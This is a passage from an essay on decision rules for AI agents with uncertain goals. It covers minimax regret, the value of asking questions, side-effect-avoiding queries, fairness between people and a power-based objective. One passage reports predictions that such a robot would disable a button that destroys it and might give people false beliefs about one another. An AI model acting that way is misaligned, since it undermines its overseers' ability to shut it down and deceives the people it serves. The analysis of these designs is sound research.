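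Nobody would choose this option, and its largest regret is 49. But it raises the best score for the dust goal from 0 to 21, so careful cleaning now has a regret of 39 for that goal. The largest regret is 31 for quick cleaning and still 30 for waiting, so the robot now waits instead of cleaning carefully. This switch can't happen under the average, the tail average or the maximum, because each action's score then depends only on that action.

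Decision theorists call the broken principle Chernoff's condition. It requires that an option worth choosing from a long menu still be worth choosing from a shorter menu that contains it. The failure is well enough known to be a student exercise, as in the University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) notes that adding a dominated option, one that is worse than some other option in every case, never changes the regret of the other options. A new option can change the choice only if it is the best one for at least one goal. At a penalty weight of 1, flooding the room is worse than waiting under all four goals, so adding it has no effect on the choice.

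A defender of the rule can answer that the sheeting is a real opportunity, and that a robot that passes it up to clean carefully leaves the investigator worse off. That is a fair reply when the robot's options are fixed by the world, but they also depend partly on its software. An update that lets the robot handle plastic sheeting could stop it from cleaning in rooms where it never uses any, and a designer who had tested the old version would have no warning.

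Minimax regret also favours hedging. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a health planner who can't tell which of two treatments is better. Under the worst-case rule, the planner gives everyone the treatment with the better worst outcome. Under minimax regret, a planner who may divide the patients gives each treatment to some of them, which limits the damage from either mistake. Similarly, if the laboratory robot may choose at random, it can reduce its largest expected regret from 18 to about 12 by cleaning carefully 53% of the time, cleaning quickly 25% of the time and waiting the rest of the time. Dividing thousands of patients between treatments is sensible, but thawing somebody's samples on one evening in four is harder to defend. A designer who wants to avoid that has to forbid random choices.

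### Regret and questions about rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared minimax regret with maximin for agents that were uncertain about their own task reward. The agent had only an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each state-action pair. It could narrow these limits by asking a user whether the reward was at least their midpoint.

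Planning to minimise regret can be treated as a game against an adversary, who picks the reward function and rival policy that maximise the agent's regret. One algorithm finds the best policy against a few of the adversary's replies, then computes the strongest reply to that policy and adds it to the list. It stops when the strongest reply causes no more regret than those already listed. Computing that reply exactly requires a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which is feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. Maximin needs much less computation, because it takes only two linear programmes.

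The agent also uses the game to choose which reward to ask about. It picks the one with the widest remaining gap between its limits, weighted by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's rival policy would collect it, because a reward that neither policy would collect does not matter. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and proved a policy optimal after fewer than 100. The minimax-regret policies were much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies. Although maximin optimises worst-case value, the minimax-regret policies also did better on that measure after the first few questions, because the regret-based questions were more useful.

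The agent still had most of its uncertainty at the end, when the total width of the limits was 67.8% of its starting value. A method that always asked about the widest remaining gap cut this to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The agent asked about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, while the maximin agent asked about 68%.

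These simulations were small, the user always answered correctly, and the uncertainty was about the agent's own task, not harm to others. They still give a good reason to treat choosing an action and choosing a question as separate uses of a combining rule.

### What an answer is worth under each rule

A standard way to decide whether to ask comes from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to agents that talk with people:

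net value of a question = expected best score after the answer − best score now − cost of asking.

The robot asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. For rules other than the average, the designer can calculate the score the robot would get for each goal if it adapted its action to the answer, then apply the rule to those scores.

If someone told the laboratory robot exactly what the next user wants, it would clean quickly for the bench and sink goals, clean carefully for the samples goal and wait for the dust goal, scoring 30, 30, 20 and 0. The table compares this full answer with two yes-or-no questions, without any deduction for asking.

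| Rule | Without asking | With a full answer | Value of a full answer | Value of "Does the user need the samples?" | Value of "Must the dust stay?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26 | 28.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% tail average of the score | 12.4 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Largest regret | 18 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Worst-case score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the average, the value of a full answer is the expected regret of the action the robot would otherwise take, which is 0.08 · 30 + 0.02 · 10 = 2.6. The question about the samples accounts for 2.4 of this. But if interrupting the laboratory manager carries a penalty of 3, the robot doesn't ask, cleans quickly and lets the samples thaw. The robot can therefore neglect a rare goal as easily when deciding whether to ask as when deciding how to act. If the designer added other goals to the list until the samples goal had a probability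 of 0.8%, the value of asking about the samples would fall to 0.24.

Under the tail average, the robot asks about the dust instead. If it learns that the dust doesn't matter, careful cleaning can no longer turn out badly, so this one question is worth as much as a full answer.

Under the worst-case rule, no question has any value. The worst answer is that the dust must stay, and after that answer the robot still waits and scores 0. The rule gives no weight to the 98% chance that the answer would free the robot to clean carefully and score 20. If asking lowers the score at all, the robot waits without asking.

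The statistician Leonard Savage made this objection to worst-case rules in 1954 and suggested minimax regret as an alternative. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, reviews a later counterargument by Giovanni Parmigiani, who found relevant experiments that a minimax-regret agent would never pay for either. Sadler replies that one can always devise some experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for, whereas under the worst-case rule there are problems where no experiment has any value. Agents that average also decline to pay for some relevant experiments.

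Information can even have negative value. According to *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent that reapplies a minimax rule after each observation may be willing to pay not to observe anything. The tail-average robot had the same reason not to read the note on the laboratory door.

The amount of uncertainty a question removes is a poor substitute for any of these values. The robot would learn most about the goal by asking "Will you use the bench?", because yes and no are almost equally likely. The answer yields about 0.97 bits of information, against 0.40 for the question about the samples and 0.14 for the one about the dust. Yet asking it is worth nothing under any of the four rules. Under the average, the robot cleans quickly whatever the answer is. Under the other three, a yes would let it clean quickly and score 30, but those rules count only the worst outcomes, which follow a no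 and stay as bad as before. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a question has no positive information value because its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the values of its actions.

### Acting strictly and asking by regret

A designer can use a strict rule for actions and minimax regret for questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) built such an agent to avoid side effects in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. The agent describes its surroundings by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sorts them into three groups: those it may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. It treats the last group as features it must not change, then uses a linear programme to find the best policy that changes only permitted features.

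In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest path would dirty a carpet. Another goes through an open door, requires the robot to move one of two boxes, and then goes through a closed door. A longer path avoids the boxes but still requires opening the closed door. The boxes might contain something fragile, and only the user knows. Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which features could matter.

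The robot begins by planning as if it could change anything, and finds the path over the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans with the carpet locked, finds a path that moves a box and opens the door, and adds those two features. It continues to lock combinations of the relevant features until no new ones appear. The relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door are excluded because no best plan would change them, whatever the user permits. The robot also doesn't need to examine a combination when a plan it has already found is still the best one, which lets it skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

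The robot may then ask the user once about at most k features. For each possible question, it imagines an adversary who chooses what the user would permit and a better question the robot could have asked. The regret is how much more valuable the robot's safe plan would have been if it had asked the better question. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. The robot always had one safe route to the switch but usually preferred walking on carpets. Their algorithm and an exhaustive search both found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret in every case, but the exhaustive search slowed down sharply as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. A greedy method that built up its question a few features at a time did about as well for small k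 and worse for larger k. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant, which gives 210 possible questions. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, all the methods did well, including random choice.

These tests also used regret to measure performance, which favours a method designed to minimise it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the user permits each change with a known probability, and measured expected regret. Their method still beat the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

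In the laboratory, the unknown features would be the dust and the plugged-in freezer. If the robot can ask about only one, it should ask about the dust, because permission to unplug the freezer is useless to a robot that may not disturb the dust. If the answer is yes, it cleans carefully and leaves the freezer running. A badly chosen question may gain the robot nothing, but it does no damage, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

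This safety depends on the user's answers being correct and on the model including every relevant feature, since the robot can't ask about one that is left out. The robot also assumes that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about another. The rule for unknown features is even stricter than the worst-case penalty, since no task reward can outweigh changing one. With a detailed enough list of features, every useful action would change an unknown feature, and the robot would have no safe way to do its task.

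### When the robot knows no safe plan

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with that situation. The robot has to complete its task, so standing still isn't a solution. It asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for every change in some plan or knows that every plan contains a forbidden change. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely. Here the robot does need a probability that the user will permit each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

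The obvious way to choose questions, which is to take the plan most likely to be acceptable and ask first about the change the user is most likely to permit, can take more questions than necessary. In one example, a robot has two routes. Both change feature 1, one also changes feature 2, and the other also changes feature 3. The user permits the change to feature 1 with a probability of 50% and each of the others with a probability of 60%. If the robot starts with feature 2 or 3, as the obvious approach recommends, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes at once.

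Finding the best order of questions takes too much computation in larger problems, so Zhang and colleagues developed two shortcuts. Both score a question by its expected progress towards finding a safe plan and towards proving that none exists. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both needed nearly as few questions as the best order. With 14 carpets, computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question, much longer than either shortcut took. Simpler methods were competitive when users permitted almost everything or almost nothing.

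The laboratory robot only ever needs to ask one question: whether it may disturb the dust. Every way of cleaning disturbs it, so a refusal means that no safe cleaning is possible, and permission allows the robot to clean carefully.

### Asking in 2026

Recent agents built on language models need help deciding when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces a method called REVOIR, which estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's task reward. On a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions. It also asked less when users could easily correct the agent afterwards. That is reasonable if the mistake is a badly stacked shelf, but a later correction can't undo the thawing of a frozen sample. Ordinary reasoning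 agents didn't adjust to how easily users could correct them, and they asked for fewer clarifications the more reasoning effort they used. Greater capability alone may therefore not make agents ask when they should.

A robot can also ask about what people forget to mention. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot arm learns from demonstrations, identifies the features its teacher neglected, and then shows pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulation, after five questions, the learned behaviour earned on average 13.0% more reward than with a standard method, and at most 30.8% more. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned better when it chose its questions this way, and better still when it also told people which feature to attend to.

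When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the simulated gains from that instruction peaked early and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. A permission question can likewise establish that the freezer matters, but not how much. The method also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and assumes that people care little about those. This filter would probably exclude an unusual wish like the investigator's interest in dust.

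Asking how much things matter takes longer. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of a heart transplant system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list against better survival after surgery. Each participant answered about 40 questions. Measured by participants' combined preferences, the current US policy achieves 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could, and a policy optimised for those preferences achieves 95%. This was feasible because the researchers assumed that a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the objectives. They prove that without some such assumption, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

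The laboratory robot also has to ask someone other than the next user, who hasn't arrived. Suppose it asks the manager, who overlooks stored samples one time in four. Under the average, asking about the samples is then worth 1.8 instead of 2.4. Under minimax regret, it is still worth 8 if the designer averages over the manager's mistakes, because the expected regret for the samples goal is 7.5, below the 10 that remains for the dust goal. But in a quarter of the cases where the next user needs the samples, the robot would unplug the freezer with the manager's approval.

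## Should several people's goals be treated like one person's possible goals?

If the robot unplugs the freezer because the manager forgot about the samples, the manager loses nothing and a researcher loses months of work. The example so far has had a single next user, and the 8% in the table was the chance that this person needs the freezer. The same table could describe a hundred regular users, eight of whom need it. Quick cleaning has an average loss of 4 in both cases, but it has a 90% chance of harming nobody when there is one user and is certain to harm ten people when there are a hundred.

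A single list of goals can therefore obscure the difference between being uncertain which goal one person has and deciding how the robot should fairly weigh several people who all exist. A sensible rule for handling that uncertainty may be a bad way to weigh those people.

*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* contrasts a risk that one person bears alone with a case where two people's interests conflict and only one of them faces the burden. Someone can reasonably think it worth risking a harm for the chance of a benefit when both would be theirs. When the benefit goes to someone else, nothing makes up for the harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which improves the manager's calendar but makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

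Counting large losses more heavily still treats one person's possible losses like several people's actual losses. Squaring each loss, for instance, gives a loss of 40 the same weight whether it is one of Ann's four possible losses or the actual loss of one person in four. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* makes a similar complaint about prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The paper argues that, despite appearances, this view fails to respect the difference between people in much the same ways as utilitarianism, which simply adds up everyone's good.

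### Fair chances or fair outcomes

Suppose Ann and Ben share the laboratory, and the robot has to make room. It can unplug a freezer that holds only Ann's samples, which does 10 units of harm to Ann. Or it can throw out an unlabelled box that is equally likely to be Ann's or Ben's, which does 10 units of harm to the owner.

| | Ann's expected loss | Ben's expected loss | Largest expected loss | Expected largest loss |
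|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug Ann's freezer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Throw out the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last two columns average the same losses and take the largest, but in a different order. If the designer averages each person's losses first and then takes the largest average, throwing out the box is better. If the designer takes the largest loss in each possible case first and then averages, the two actions are equally bad, because somebody loses 10 whatever happens. *Inequality and Uncertainty (2006)* calls this choice the "ex ante/ex post" problem. A policymaker who cares about equality can try to equalise what people expect to get or what they actually get.

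Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study the same choice for a planner who has to place a facility, such as a library, after people report where they live. If two people live at −1 and 1 on a line, the planner can toss a coin and build at one of their homes. Each person then expects to travel a distance of 1, as they would if the library stood in the middle, but one of them will actually travel 2. The expected largest loss can never be smaller than the largest expected loss. They argue for minimizing the largest expected loss because their model already assumes that people judge a lottery by its expected loss. Honest reports are also easier to get under this goal. On a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost reported homes gives nobody a reason to lie and makes the largest expected distance as small as possible. No method that keeps people honest can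 guarantee an expected largest distance below 1.5 times the optimum.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning (2022)* takes the opposite view. One policy in its example gives a reward of 1 to one of two users, chosen at random, and nothing to the other. A second policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy is better and perfectly fair when judged by expected rewards, but it leaves one user with nothing in every episode. The paper therefore scores the fairness of each episode and averages the scores, even though this is harder to compute.

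In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey explains Harsanyi's theorem that a criterion which maximises expected social value and always respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Such a sum ignores how utility is distributed, so a designer who wants to give equality extra weight must drop one of the two requirements.

Those who equalise expectations drop the first, which can lead to odd behaviour. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to unplug Ann's freezer or Ben's. Before the toss, the largest expected loss to either person is 5. If the coin lands against Ann, unplugging her freezer would raise that figure to 10, while tossing again would keep it at 5. A robot that reapplied its rule after each toss would therefore keep tossing and never unplug either freezer.

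Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the second requirement. Their real-life case is a US task force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend mammograms. In the laboratory, suppose that exactly one of 100 users needs the frozen samples and nobody knows which one. That user loses 40 if the cleaning is quick, and everyone loses 0.5 if it is careful. Each user therefore expects to lose 0.4 from quick cleaning and 0.5 from careful cleaning, so all of them would choose quick cleaning. But the designer knows that quick cleaning will make one user lose 40 to spare the other 99 a loss of 0.5 each. If the designer knew who that user was, quick cleaning would look like a bad choice, and the user's identity is the only information the designer lacks.

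Fair chances are easier to defend when the same decision comes up often. If the robot threw out an unlabelled box every week, Ann and Ben would each lose about half of the discarded boxes in the long run. But someone who suffers a single, irreversible loss gets little comfort from having had a fair chance of avoiding it.

### The worst-off agent

Alamdari and colleagues include a rule for several people that averages first. For each agent i they list possible value functions Vᵢⱼ with probabilities pᵢⱼ, and the learning agent's final reward is

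γ · min over i of [ αᵢ · Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · Vᵢⱼ(end) ],

where αᵢ is the weight on agent i. The sum gives the value that each agent can expect, and the minimum picks out the agent who can expect least. They took the idea from the maximin or "Rawlsian" social welfare function, which measures how well a society does by how well its worst-off member does. This answers a different question from the worst case over one person's goals. Harsanyi's traveller who refuses to fly protects the same person who gives up the better job, whereas Rawls was concerned with what some people may gain at the expense of others.

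*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* defines minimum welfare in the same order, as the lowest expected return of any agent. It also lists a softer rule, the generalised Gini function, which sorts the agents by expected return and gives more weight to those who do worse. This function is the counterpart for people of the spectral risk measures that lie between the average and the maximum.

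The designer can turn the rule into a penalty by replacing the lowest expected value with the largest expected loss. The robot's choice then depends on whose goals are on the list.

| Who uses the laboratory | Penalty, quick | Penalty, careful | The robot … |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the four original goals and probabilities | 4 | 2.76 | cleans quickly |
| Ann, who wants the bench or the sink, and Ben, who wants the samples (80%) or the dust (20%) | 40 | 9.6 | cleans carefully |
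| Four people, each with one known goal | 40 | 40 | waits |

The rule is the same as the expected-loss penalty when there is one person, and the same as the worst-case penalty when there are four people whose goals are certain. With Ann and Ben, it gives the same penalties as the 10% tail average, because Ben's two goals fill that tail. A designer who uses this rule has to decide how many people the list describes before choosing how cautious to be.

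Raising a person's weight αᵢ can also reduce their protection. Suppose Ann can expect a value of 80 and Ben 60, so the rule protects Ben. If a designer doubles Ben's weight to protect him more, his weighted value becomes 120, the minimum becomes Ann's 80, and small losses to Ben no longer count. A larger weight does have the intended effect if all the values are negative, as in a grid where every step has a reward of −1. Expressing the rule in losses avoids this confusion.

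Alamdari and colleagues report no experiment with this rule, but they did test a sum over people with a separate weight for each. In that test, three agents want to reach an exit, the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 when someone walks through it. With a weight of 0 on agent 2, the learning agent crossed the garden. With a weight of 1, it took a longer path. With a weight of 10, it also lost 50 by building a fence, which forced agent 3 to take the longer path too. The harm to agent 2 from a crossing was the same in all three cases, so the weight alone determined how much the other two agents gave up to prevent it.

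### Power within a person and between people

Heitzig and Potham use different rules for the two questions, and the rules pull in opposite directions. Their robot has no task reward. It tries to increase people's power, which they define in steps. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay and calculated from a model of how people behave. The person's power is

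I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

measured in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has log₂(4 · 0.25) = 0 bits. Without the square, both would have 1 bit.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. The measure must depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are. It must favour reliability, which requires an exponent above 1. Multiplying all of a person's chances by the same factor must not change the ranking of situations, which leads to a power function. Power must also add up across unrelated situations, which leads to the logarithm. The axioms don't require an exponent of exactly 2, but that choice makes the scale symmetric. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and a person who faces the same k outcomes at random, with no influence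 over them, has −log₂ k.

Across people, the formula is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I),

with one term for each person. The number ξ sets how strongly the measure dislikes inequality, and their 2025 experiment used ξ = 1. Suppose Ann has 3 bits, or eight certain options, and Ben has 1 bit, or two options. Then P is about 0.68. If both have 2 bits, P is 1, although the total number of bits is the same.

Two of the axioms for people have no counterpart among the axioms for goals. Under the first, adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so the measure is mainly about people who lack power. Under the second, some losses to one person must be impossible to offset with any gain to an equally powerful person. At ξ = 1, for example, if Ann and Ben each have two options and Ben loses one, P falls no matter how many options Ann gains. Heitzig and Potham connect this protection of a person's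 last choice with minimal individual rights.

The protection is weaker when many other people stand to gain. The corollary guarantees it against gains to k other people only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person at ξ = 1. If two others each go from two options to more than four, the measure counts Ben's last choice as worth sacrificing. A guarantee against gains to a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10.

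The aversion to inequality applies to bits of power, not to people's chances. Suppose Ann and Ben can each always attain one goal, such as leaving the room. Ann also has a 50% chance of getting the bench, and Ben has a 50% chance of finding intact samples. If the robot can change these chances to 90% for Ann and 10% for Ben, it does so at ξ = 1, because this raises P from about −0.68 to −0.63. Squaring the chances rewards Ann's gain more than the formula for people penalises Ben's loss. At ξ = 2, the robot slightly prefers the equal chances.

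Heitzig and Potham first combine people's power at each moment, then combine the results across moments and uncertain futures. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben loses their last choice, one of them will have none whichever way it lands, so the measure counts that state in full. Their appendix also describes the opposite order, in which the robot works out each person's lifetime power before comparing people. They chose the first order mostly for practical reasons. It gives a learning algorithm a reward at each moment, and it is more common in applied economics, though philosophers more often use the second.

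### What their robot would do

Heitzig and Potham prove how a robot with this objective would tend to behave in some small model situations. It would limit the options it offers people, because people who make mistakes do worse with too many. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. With a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask once before obeying. It would commit in advance to particular responses so that people could plan around them. In most cases it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help.

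All of these proofs involve one person. The 2026 paper's predictions about several people are hypotheses without formal analysis. According to these hypotheses, the robot would usually divide resources equally between two people, at least if power grows in proportion to resources. It would be more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate.

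The 2025 grid experiment, in which the robot unlocked a door, also had only one person, so the sum over people had a single term and the experiment provides no evidence about inequality.

### Giving up a person's least attainable goal

Suppose a user has a 70% chance of getting the bench and a 30% chance of finding intact samples. If a robot changes these to 90% and 10%, the sum of squares rises from 0.58 to 0.82. The penalties in earlier sections count only drops, so the gain on the bench goal doesn't offset the loss of 20 percentage points on the samples goal. That loss is the largest, and a small enough tail of the worst losses contains little else.

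Heitzig and Potham defend their rule by arguing that an option is worth more to people if they can depend on it. The rule also avoids two problems with judging by the worst case. A hopeless goal adds nothing to the sum, so harm to the others still counts. And one fragile goal can't block every action, because it is only one term among many.

The argument for protecting the least attainable goal is that the user may not be free to choose another. Heitzig and Potham assume that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them, so a person who loses one option still has the rest. But a researcher whose thesis depends on the frozen samples can't switch to wanting the bench. The robot lists several goals only because it doesn't know which one the researcher has, and keeping the others attainable doesn't help that researcher.

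Squaring also makes each further loss to a goal count for less. A fall from 30% to 20% lowers the sum by 0.05, the next fall to 10% by 0.03, and the last fall to zero by only 0.01. A robot that makes many small decisions could therefore gradually sacrifice a goal it would have protected at the start. The protection between people doesn't help much, since it depends on a person's total power. If Ben has eleven certain goals and loses the samples, Ben's power falls by only 0.14 bits, even if the samples were the one thing Ben needed.

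I think the disagreement is largely about which question the list is supposed to answer.

If the goals are options a person can choose from, reliability matters and a weak option is a small loss. If only one of them is real and the robot doesn't know which, a low chance of success is a reason for more care. Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course, in which the robot starts out not knowing a person's goals, learns about them, and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by its current beliefs. A robot that learned about the thesis would give most of the weight to the samples.

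### Comparing losses between people

Any rule that combines different people's losses has to compare Ann's loss of 10 with Ben's loss of 10. Alamdari and colleagues use weights that could correct for differences in scale, but they note that the right weights may be hard to find. Ann's choices between risks can't supply these weights, because they show only how her losses compare with one another.

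The rules react differently if a designer gets one person's scale wrong. Suppose there are 100 people and the designer accidentally multiplies all of Ben's values by ten.

| Rule | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Average loss | Ben's losses count ten times as much |
| Largest loss | Ben decides most choices in which Ben loses anything |
| Average of the ten largest losses | Ben is usually among the ten, and the inflated loss raises their average |
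| Lowest attainable value, all values positive | Ben looks better off and loses protection |
| Product of attainable values | None |

If everyone's true losses are equal, Ben's share of the total rises from 1% to about 9% with the average and to 100% with the maximum. The lowest attainable value also depends on where each person's scale starts, since adding 50 to all of Ben's values would make Ben look better off without changing any loss.

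The product of people's values is known as Nash social welfare. Stretching one person's scale doesn't change how it ranks actions, because every action's score rises by the same factor. But each person's scale still needs a meaningful zero, and if anyone's value is zero whatever the robot does, every action scores zero and the score no longer reflects harm to everyone else.

Asking people how much they would lose gives them a reason to exaggerate, because a larger reported loss brings more protection under either the average or the maximum. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's planner has an easier task because every loss is a distance, so the planner knows how to compare them, though people can still lie about where they live.

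### What a scale from 0 to 1 solves

Heitzig and Potham measure goal attainment as a probability, which runs from 0 to 1, so nobody can inflate the value of a single goal. But a common range doesn't make the stakes equal. If Ann and Ben have the same other options, a fall from 100% to 60% in Ann's chance of getting the bench counts the same as an equal fall in Ben's chance of finding irreplaceable samples. The designer has decided to treat these losses as equal, and the probabilities are not evidence that they are.

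Ann's measured power also depends on how finely the designer divides her goals. Suppose the designer splits each one into two goals as attainable as the original, such as using the bench with the lamp on and using it with the lamp off. The sum of squares doubles and her measured power rises by one bit, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. Because the formula for people favours those with less power, Ann then gets less protection. A developer could therefore weaken someone's claim just by describing that person's goals in more detail.

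Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing many variations of a goal distorts the measure. One remedy in their appendix is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the number of goals then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, and they had warned in 2025 that single-state goals cause problems when someone refines the model.
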